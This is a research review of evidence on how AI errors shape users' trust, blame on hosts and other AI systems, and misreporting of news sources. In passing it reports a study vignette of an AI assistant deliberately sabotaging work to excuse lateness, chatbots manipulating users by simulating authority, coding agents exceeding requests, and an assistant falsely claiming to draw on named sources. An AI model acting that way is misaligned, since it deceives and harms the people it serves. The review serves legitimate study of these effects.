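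They also compared messages within the same conversation. Across all conversations, users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Within a conversation, the difference was −2.9 points overall and +3.9 points in conversations with at least ten qualifying messages. The within-conversation comparison tends to underestimate such effects in short conversations. A corrected estimate for conversations with at least five qualifying messages was +7.6 points, but it is rather unstable. The true effect is probably positive but much smaller than the table suggests.

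Even a small effect might not reflect a loss of trust, because a user whose correction is met with another wrong answer has good reason to challenge the chatbot again, whatever they think of it in general. The share of answers that users questioned also stayed fairly level throughout conversations.

Users did most of their questioning in a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying messages, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. Technical errors may be easier to notice because users can see when a program fails to run.

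### Whether users question the wrong answers

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared how users reacted to correct and incorrect answers. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly contradicted or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. Language models judged whether ChatGPT's position was correct and whether the user pushed back in reply, by doubting or rejecting the answer or insisting on their own view. The table shows how often the 1,777 users who replied pushed back.

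| | ChatGPT judged correct | ChatGPT judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT contradicted the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| ChatGPT endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often when ChatGPT disagreed with them, but only about 5 points more often when it was wrong. If we count pushback as rejecting an answer, their sensitivity to errors, in signal detection terms, was only about 0.15 when ChatGPT contradicted them and 0.30 when it endorsed what they said.

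The judgements of correctness are uncertain because two language models agreed only moderately on them. In a sample of 150 contradictions that the second model judged, users pushed back against 14% of those it rated correct and 27% of those it rated incorrect, a larger difference than under the first model's ratings. Some of the "incorrect" contradictions were unwarranted refusals or objections rather than factual errors.

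Still, the pattern fits Olsson's model, in which people judge a source partly by whether its claims match what they already believe. Similarly, *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* reports that drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. The drivers may sometimes have been right, but a user who judges claims this way will miss errors they already believe. In Huang's data, when ChatGPT endorsed a user's mistaken position, the user let it pass about 88% of the time.

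### What the records leave out

Biswas and Lin analyzed only answers that received a reply, so they left out users who saw a wrong answer and left, and could have missed the strongest reactions to errors. In a smaller sample that included people who never replied, Huang found that users left slightly more often after a contradiction than after an endorsement. Researchers also cannot tell from the records whether someone who left was angry, satisfied or interrupted.

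Conversation records also leave out any checking users do elsewhere. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. They may have been less careful because the result looked finished. But Anthropic points out that they may have tested the app, shown the draft to a colleague, or had a task where facts mattered less.

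Challenges do not measure private trust either. One user may correct a chatbot because they expect it to do better on a second try, while another may stop believing it without saying so and carry on with a less important task. Biswas and Lin's labels also do not depend on whether the user was right, so a person who wrongly "corrects" a true answer counts as challenging it.

The conversations in ShareChat may also be unusual, because people chose to make them public, some probably because the chatbot had made a striking mistake. Biswas and Lin studied what happened within conversations, so their results do not show whether people who caught an error came back to the chatbot later.

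### Use before and after an error

To measure how an error affects later use, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they encounter one and compare them with similar people who did not. Few field studies do this. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies and cites only two as evidence that trust collapsed after people saw errors. Each study below provides part of the data needed for such a comparison.

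*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) covers three months of conversations in 2017 between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's customer service chatbot. The chatbot failed to understand the user, or misunderstood them, in 9.4% of exchanges. After a first failure, 14.9% of users abandoned the chatbot, meaning they stayed away for more than ten days. After a second failure in a row, 25.9% did.

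The increase suggests that repeated failures drive people away, but the study has no comparison group. Users averaged only 1.7 sessions each, so many would have left after a successful conversation too. People who ran into two failures in a row may also have had requests that the chatbot could not handle. The errors were also easy to spot, since a customer who asks about a loan and gets "I'm not sure about your meaning" knows that the chatbot has failed. The results may not apply to answers that are fluent but false.

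Programmers often stay and correct the system when it makes a mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with AI agents that write and edit code. In about 91% of cases where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, it fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked, but they did so in only 13% of those cases. These figures don't show whether developers gave the agent less work afterwards.

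People who know about failures are not always more cautious. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers. This held after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions carelessly may have more incidents to be aware of, so the finding does not show that incidents make people careless.

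The longest record comes from medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool to flag possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in its first year and 12% by the second. When the tool found no clot, they overruled it only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

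Reliance on the tool therefore rose over a period in which radiologists had many chances to see it err. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that its findings were usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, and they add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The rise partly reversed among the radiologists most inclined to disagree. This group rejected about 65% of positive findings in the first year, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five, although these were not necessarily the same people. The study does not separately measure what a radiologist did after a particular false alarm.

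Clinic staff in Oregon described a more lasting reaction to older, rule-based software. In *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon*, they said past inaccurate alerts had made them distrust all alerts, including new ones. One nurse explained, "It's not about the tool, it's about the culture history." But others relied on the alerts more as they became convinced the alerts were appropriate. These are recollections, so they cannot show how much the staff trusted alerts before the errors.

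The best field evidence of calibrated distrust comes from a child-welfare agency whose software sometimes showed staff miscalculated risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the staff's decisions about which calls to investigate with the displayed scores and the correct ones. The decisions matched the correct scores more closely, so staff had partly compensated for the mistakes while still using the tool. Unlike most chatbot users, they had other information about each case that could make a wrong score look odd. The study does not show how their trust changed when they noticed a mistake.

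For driving aids, the closest evidence still comes from the laboratory. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants watched 20 videos of a self-driving car and rated their trust in it. Their ratings for a video in which the car failed differed significantly from those for the videos just before and after it. So trust can change quickly in both directions, at least among people who are at no risk of a crash.

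### Use and trust

Field evidence is thin, and the growing use of chatbots does not establish that people trust them more or that errors do not bother them. The interviews in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) show why. One participant, Rhonda, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because it had helped her in other ways, including to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Another participant, a medical student, laughed it off when he discovered that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice, and he became no more cautious.

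Errors did not noticeably change how much people used AI if they also felt that it gave them more control over their lives. Rhonda may well trust the chatbot less with her next deadline and still talk to it every day. Total use can also rise because new users join who have not yet seen an error, because employers require it, or because people find more tasks where a mistake does little harm.

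## Experiments on blame for other AI systems and for the host

An AI system's mistake can also change what people think of other AI systems and of the company or public body that offered the one that failed. Conversation records contain little about either effect, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a failure and then answer questions.

### Failures that count against other systems

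*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on reactions to AI failures in government. Participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then judged how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to fail at the same kind of work.

In Study 1a, 205 people read a version of a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-provided home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Some participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.84 for its human employee.

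Longoni and colleagues call this effect algorithmic transference. They found a similar gap among 300 people who matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity (4.81 versus 4.30), and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 versus 4.78). The effect is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation in Study 1a. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time.

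All of these participants read about a failure, so it is unclear how much of the gap the story caused. People may have expected an algorithm to be worse at this job before reading the story. The general aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found is more than half as large as the gap in Study 1a, although their result covers many other tasks and measures.

### The belief that AI systems are all alike

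Longoni and colleagues explain the effect with the social psychology finding that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. If a group's members are all alike, a fact about one is good evidence about the others.

The 502 participants in Study 2 first learned that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong on average, so that they all started with the same error rate in mind. After reading about a failure in Michigan, they again rated failure as more likely for another state's algorithm (5.44) than for another state's employee (4.77). They also rated the algorithms that do such work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people who do it (4.46).

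A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, attributed 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap to perceived similarity. The remaining 0.19 points could have been due to chance. Participants rated similarity after judging the second state, so some may have called the algorithms similar to justify their earlier prediction. Their scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to the gap.

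Study 3 is better evidence because it directly changed beliefs about how much the states' algorithms, or employees, had in common. Half of its 403 participants also read that they had very little in common. The reason given for the algorithms was that different contractors had trained them.

| Likelihood that the second state gets it wrong | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
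| Added information that they differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The added text reduced the gap from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. A general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite the text, so the lack of a no-failure group is also less worrying. The text may have reassured people in other ways, for instance by mentioning professional contractors.

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people's inference is perhaps unwarranted, because US agencies buy their systems from various firms or build their own. But participants in the other studies didn't know that, and those who learned it in Study 3 mostly stopped generalising. Some spillover is reasonable when people don't know whether two systems are related. Suppose a newcomer expects an airline's assistant to be right 90% of the time, lowers that to 60% after it makes an error, and thinks there is an even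 chance that a rival airline uses the same system. The newcomer should then expect the rival's assistant to be right 75% of the time, halfway between the two figures.

Chatbots are often related. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The belief that AI systems are all alike may therefore be more accurate for chatbots than for benefit calculators. It still misleads people when an error came from something specific to one host, such as an outdated page of luggage rules that an airline gave its assistant.

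### Consequences for agencies that made no mistake

In Study 4, the gap between algorithms and people grew with participants' discomfort about new technology. The gap was statistically significant only among participants who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, a cutoff slightly below the average score of 3.41.

In Study 5, 304 people read that a state review had found most of Michigan's disability calculations wrong, and then judged a planned system in Ohio. They rated the likelihood of wrong calculations at 5.39 if an algorithm decided alone, 4.60 if a person decided, and 4.30 if an algorithm assisted a person who made the final decision. Human oversight removed the spillover from Michigan's algorithm. Whether oversight deserves that much confidence depends on how well the person catches errors, and the advice-taking data that Berger and colleagues pooled suggest that people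 are rather bad at this. The study does not show what happens to trust when a system under human oversight fails.

In three further studies, participants indicated on a scale whether they would apply for a public service they needed if their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to handle claims. Higher numbers mean greater reluctance.

| Service | Reluctance, algorithm | Reluctance, person | Share of the gap that expected errors explain |
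|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 25% |
| Benefits for families with children | 3.97 | 2.93 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 24% |

Participants were more reluctant to apply after hearing of an algorithm's failure elsewhere than after hearing of a person's, although they still leaned towards applying for both kinds of benefits. The expectation of errors appears to explain only a quarter to a third of this difference (last column, calculated from the published mediation results). Much of the rest may be a dislike of having an algorithm decide one's case at all, which people could feel without hearing of any failure.

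In Study 7, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to make the same mistake. The ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Those who read about a brand mostly assumed that people had made the decisions. So a company may suffer more from a competitor's failure if news reports blame "an algorithm" than if they name only the competitor.

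The largest effect appeared in Study 8, on trust in the host. Two hundred people read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island, who had done nothing wrong. The average was 2.52 out of 7 if the Rhode Island police used an algorithm and 4.02 if they used a person. Expected errors again explained only about a quarter of this difference.

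An agency can lose trust by using AI even if no error comes to light. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) gave people in the United Kingdom descriptions of human or AI-assisted work on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI decisions are hard to understand, reverse or challenge. The police study's results may partly reflect such worries, since no group in it read about an algorithm that had not failed.

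### When the AI does wrong on purpose

A wrong answer about luggage rules suggests that an assistant lacks knowledge, whereas sabotage suggests that it would use its knowledge against people, so making it more capable could make matters worse. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied sabotage in *The AI Double Standard*. Some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble for poor performance. Others read that the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure, which provides the baseline that Longoni and colleagues lacked.

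In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant, then rated that assistant and all assistants of the same kind. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | After the ordinary download | After the sabotage | Rise |
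|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The sabotage damaged the reputations of both the AI and the human assistants, by amounts that did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). But one AI's sabotage also damaged the reputation of AIs in general, while one human's sabotage hardly affected the reputation of humanity. Participants also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern after an AI's sabotage.

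Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but the difference is in how much opinions changed. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. People have far more experience of humans than of AIs, so by the Bayesian benchmark their opinion of humans should change less. The second experiment simultaneously changed the assistant's name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups that people rated, so it can't show which change protected opinions of humans.

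These ratings measure expected morality, and people could think an assistant honest but badly informed. But when a chatbot gave students wrong advice in a study by Jones and colleagues, the students thought deception about as likely as honest error. If an airline's assistant wrongly denies a passenger a refund, the passenger might also suspect that the airline intended it.

When people blame an AI more, they don't always blame the people behind it more. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment that used stories based on publicised AI failures. Participants thought the AI was more in the wrong when the story involved a moral violation, but their view of the organisation, programmers and users did not change.

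### When an algorithm protects the brand

People may think less badly of a company after a mistake if they see an algorithm, rather than its staff, as the cause. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested this in several experiments. In one of them, 403 people read about an investment company that relied on either an algorithm or a human manager. Without an error, they rated the company about equally (5.55 with the algorithm and 5.31 with the manager). After an error that lost customers money, the rating was 4.55 if the algorithm was at fault and 3.63 if the manager was. The algorithm's error therefore lowered the company's rating about 60% as much as the manager's did.

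People's behaviour also differed. In one experiment, an electronics company apologised for a charity advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants then donated an average of 21 cents of their $1.50 pay to the charity through the company if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if managers had. In a laboratory study, 177 students copied out a newspaper article and then heard that the computer had lost their work. When the administrator blamed an algorithm, 64% agreed to repeat the task, compared with 42% when the administrator blamed a human. Srinivasan and Abi interpret this as a response to Qualtrics, whose software the students were using, but some students may instead have been annoyed with the laboratory staff.

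Their explanation is that people see less agency in an algorithm, meaning less capacity to intend and to act, and so hold it less responsible for the harm. In a study of 251 people who read about a Fiat Chrysler car recall, participants rated the algorithm lower than employees on both agency and responsibility. They also rated the brand 0.42 points higher when the algorithm was at fault. But the proposed chain, from less agency to less responsibility to a higher brand rating, accounts for only 0.13 of those points.

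In the same analysis, however, at equal levels of responsibility, people who saw more agency in whoever made the error liked the brand more. This association favoured the human employees by about 0.38 points, which more than offsets the 0.13. On these estimates, perceived agency as a whole does not explain why people liked the brand more when an algorithm made the error, and most of that difference has some other cause.

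### When the protection disappears

Srinivasan and Abi also tested when people stop being more forgiving of algorithms. The table shows attitudes to the brand after an error. Higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes.

| Error | Algorithm at fault | People at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bad investments, unnamed program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Bad investments, program called "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
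| Offensive tweets, machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions, wrong test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, unfair personality ratings | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothes chosen without the customer's involvement | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Clothes chosen in dialogue with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The investment and Twitter studies each had one human group, which appears twice in the table. The algorithm lost its advantage when it had a human name, could learn or held a dialogue with the customer. In rating personality, a subjective task, the algorithm's mistakes harmed the brand more than people's did.

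A company chatbot usually has several of these features. It often has a name, runs on machine learning and talks with the customer, and some of its tasks call for judgement. Companies should therefore not expect the leniency that people showed towards an unnamed program working in the background. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested a chatbot with all of these features.

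The evidence on human-like design is also mixed, possibly because a name can lead people both to blame a machine and to sympathise with it. *Call it robot* proposes that people see more agency in a self-service machine when it is called a "robot", and then judge the service more favourably after a failure. This contradicts the result for "Charles" but fits the unexpected association between agency and liking in the recall study.

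Evidence of learning raised trust in the algorithm in the work by Reich, Kaju and Maglio, but in the Twitter study, saying that the algorithm learned from past data removed the company's protection from blame. A company that advertises a learning system may therefore lead people to trust the system's future answers more but forgive the company less for past mistakes.

Promises of human supervision seem to involve a similar conflict. In a second study of the Fiat Chrysler recall, the company announced either more human supervision or more technological supervision. After an algorithm's error, people rated the brand 4.13 with human supervision and 4.71 with technological supervision. After a human error, they rated it 4.63 with human supervision and 4.15 with technological supervision. In the earlier recall study, the company announced no remedy, and people rated the brand 4.59 after the algorithm's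 error and 4.17 after the human one. The two studies had different participants, but the comparison suggests that promising human supervision after an algorithm's error lowered ratings of the brand.

The benefit study in which human oversight removed the spillover measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Longoni and colleagues asked whether a different state's system would make errors, while Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of the company that had already failed. Announcing human supervision can make future errors seem less likely while reminding people that somebody could have prevented the one that happened. People may also prefer a remedy that matches the cause, which would explain why the order reversed after human errors.

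### Service robots and the firms behind them

Experiments on service robots suggest that using a machine can increase blame on the host. In *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020) asked 331 people to imagine checking in at a hotel with either a robot or a human receptionist. The table shows their answers after the service failed. They rated responsibility from 1 to 5 and how much they expected the failure to happen again from 1 to 7.

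| | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist responsible | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Hotel responsible | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| Likely to happen again | 6.21 | 5.68 |

After a service failure, people held a robot receptionist 0.86 points less responsible than a human one, and they held the hotel 0.30 points more responsible when the receptionist was a robot. The increase in blame for the hotel was about a third of the decrease for the receptionist. Participants rated the two separately, and some may have attributed the failure to other causes. After good service, neither difference was statistically significant.

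A second experiment, set in a restaurant with 229 participants, compared a human waiter with a robot described either as repeating fixed routines or as able to analyse and learn. People held the restaurant more responsible for the fixed robot's failure than for the human's (3.99 against 3.63). The rating for the learning robot was in between, at 3.84, and did not differ significantly from either. People thought the learning robot's failure was a little less likely to happen again than the fixed robot's (5.94 against 6.25), but more likely than the human's (5.43).

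These results may be compatible with those of Srinivasan and Abi. A receptionist is one employee, so customers can blame the receptionist for having a bad day and excuse the hotel. The hotel loses that excuse when a robot replaces the receptionist. In many of the brand experiments, by contrast, the people at fault were managers or a company's employees as a group, who are hard to separate from the company. Replacing them with an algorithm gives the company an excuse it would not otherwise have.

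The studies also measured different outcomes. Belanche and colleagues asked who was responsible, while Srinivasan and Abi mostly asked how much people liked the brand. A customer can hold a hotel fully responsible for its robot's mistake and still be less angry than if a careless receptionist had made it.

Holding the host responsible seems more defensible. The company chose and tested the system, and a faulty program can give every customer the same wrong answer until someone fixes it. A single employee's mistake is weaker evidence of how the company will treat the next customer. For the same reason, the belief that a robot's failure is more likely to happen again is reasonable.

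### Where blame goes when the AI cannot carry it

Asking only about the company can hide how people divide blame. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked people about chatbot errors, participants distinguished between "the code", "the programmer" and "the company stakeholder". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that blame varied with what went wrong. When a chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

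Nguyen and colleagues examined who gets the AI's share of the blame when people cannot assign it to the AI. Under American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. The researchers had 199 people act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four stories about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer", which corresponds to the host. They then learned that the AI system could bear no fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

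At first, 36% of participants said the AI system was partly at fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% to 40% of judgements on the two cases where the host had also contributed to the harm, and in 10% to 16% of judgements on the other two. So people who blame the AI are not necessarily excusing the host. Participants' tendency to see AI systems in daily life as having minds was at most weakly related to how much they blamed the AI.

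Three participants who began with the same division in the manuscript case show how differently people can reassign the AI's share.

| | Victim | Host | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the host. The second raised all the other shares in proportion. The third moved blame to the victim and the user, and the host ended up with less than before.

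Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the host should take all of that share, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). This standard counts the second participant's answer as leakage, though that person may only have kept the remaining parties' shares in proportion. If the AI's share should instead be split in proportion, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), which is a better estimate of how often people actively moved blame away from the host. Even that may be too high, because some people would probably have given different numbers the second time anyway, and no comparison group divided the fault twice under the same rules.

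*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* compares how people judged AI-related harm in stories with and without a developer. When the story included a developer, people assigned less causal responsibility to the human user, but their view of the AI hardly changed. They held the developer responsible even when the AI acted with considerable autonomy. Their judgements differed little between a developer that had ignored safety evaluations for profit and one that had never carried them out. A developer is not always the host, but users probably get more of the blame when they don't notice that a company is behind the system.

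### Control, harm and choice

People may blame a host more if they think it could have controlled the system. Belanche and colleagues' participants seem to have treated the robot as the hotel's own product, and calling it a learning machine only slightly weakened that view. A disclaimer may reduce the host's blame by suggesting that the user accepted the risk. One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* thought both the model and the company were responsible but said, "The disclaimer puts the company in a grey area." It would take an experiment to show whether disclaimers reduce blame in general.

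Jörling, Böhm and Paluch found in *Service Robots* that people felt less in control of a more autonomous robot and took less credit when things went well. But this loss of control did not change how responsible they felt when things went badly. A company therefore can't assume that customers will blame themselves for a failure just because they gave the instructions.

Greater harm seems to make people look for someone who can answer for it. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people judged risky decisions by a human, an AI or a corporation. When the decision caused harm, people blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation. In another experiment they describe, by Hong, 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident, and more severe accidents drew more blame. Neither experiment measured blame for a host that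 used the AI. Srinivasan and Abi left out disasters with many deaths because they expected extremely negative reactions whether an algorithm or a human was at fault. If they are right, having an algorithm at fault would protect a brand least after such disasters, when the company most needs protection.

It is also unclear how much people's reactions depend on who chose the system. In the brand experiments, the company decided to use the algorithm and customers had no say. Srinivasan and Abi suggest that this may be why people were more forgiving than in the forecasting experiments, where participants decided whether to rely on a model. But customers might equally be angrier about a system that a company forced on them. Testing this would require giving the same wrong answer to customers who had picked the chatbot over a human agent and to customers who had no alternative.

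## Audits and surveys on sources that AI misreports

A host chooses its AI system and can switch it off, but a newspaper that an assistant misquotes has no such control and may never learn of the mistake. The mistake can reduce a reader's trust in the newspaper only if the reader notices that something is wrong and holds the newspaper at least partly responsible.

In audits, experts compare AI answers with the sources they cite to measure how often assistants misreport them. Surveys measure how much people trust the answers and how often they say they open the original, which gives a rough idea of how many could notice a mistake. Only an experiment can show that an assistant's mistake leads readers to blame the newspaper it misreports and trust it less, because people have many other reasons to trust or distrust a newspaper.

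### The broadcasters' audit

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led a test of four assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries.

Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant between 24 May and 10 June. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In every prompt, the broadcasters asked the assistant to use their material where possible, and those that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the blocks. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from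 fact, and whether the assistant added its own opinions. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria had similar thresholds.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The last column of the table covers only answers that contained direct quotes.

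| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the significant sourcing problems. Without it, the published counts give a rate of 18%.

The 31% also counts answers that had no links to specific content, as 42% of Gemini's did, so it isn't the share of answers that credited a source with something it didn't say. The answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content give a better estimate of misattribution. The assistant seriously misstated or misquoted that content in 15% of them, and in 6% it added opinions that readers might take for the broadcaster's.

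Some of the mistakes would be hard for a reader to spot. Perplexity wrote that surrogacy was illegal in Czechia "according to Czech Radio", but Czech law neither bans nor permits it. ChatGPT cited the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the claim that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary, but the SRF article described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. The BBC had reported that trial, so a reader who opened the link might still have missed the mistake unless they checked the date.

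The broadcasters had a stake in the results. Their journalists judged how assistants had treated their own employers' work, and the EBU is pressing technology companies for changes on its members' behalf. Project teams rechecked every significant problem that the journalists had flagged, which was more likely to catch problems flagged in error than problems the journalists had missed. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of that spread may be because some journalists marked more strictly than others.

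Prompts that named an outlet may have caused some of the misattributions. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the journalists noted a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify. When the American broadcaster NPR asked Gemini to use NPR sources, the answer was presented as drawing on them but listed 11 sources, none from NPR. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed the instruction only in its wording. People who don't name an outlet might see fewer false credits. But the test may have understated other errors, because the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance and so included few breaking stories, which assistants are known to handle badly.

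### Newer systems

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The questions differed between rounds, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants, so these figures show only the general direction of change.

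*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 factual questions based on same-day stories from six regional BBC services. The best systems answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but did 11% to 13% worse when they had to write their own answers. These results are not comparable with the EBU's 45%, because a chatbot can pick the right fact from a list and still write an answer with missing context or a faulty citation.

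Models that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across the six models, the rank correlation between citing and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only six models, the correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be significant, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

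An assistant can misreport an article even when its only task is to summarise it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) scored summaries of news articles by three web browsers with built-in AI. The average accuracy score was 82.1% for articles from NBC News, 80.8% for CBS News and 79.0% for Fox News. These averages don't mean that one summary in five was wrong. Scores differed more between browsers than between these three outlets. For NBC News, the best browser scored 88.6% and the worst 76.4%.

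Some newer tests measure a different property of sources. The source-quality score in *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, depends on what type of source an answer cites and whether a state controls the outlet. An answer would lose no points for attributing an invented story to a respected newspaper. The score excludes answers that cite nothing, whereas the EBU's journalists counted them as seriously flawed.

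The EBU's 15% is therefore an estimate for the free assistants of mid-2025. The rate is probably lower today because accuracy has improved since then, but we can't tell how much lower from accuracy scores and citation counts.

### How many readers could notice

A reader can notice a misreported source by already knowing the facts or by opening the original, though opening it may not be enough. Journalists in the EBU's audit reported that checking an answer thoroughly could take several hours, partly because the cited pages often didn't contain the claim.

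The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences around the world every year. In 2026, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to the original source from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

The 4% who said they often click through are a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of those users often click through, but because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. The answers are also self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are.

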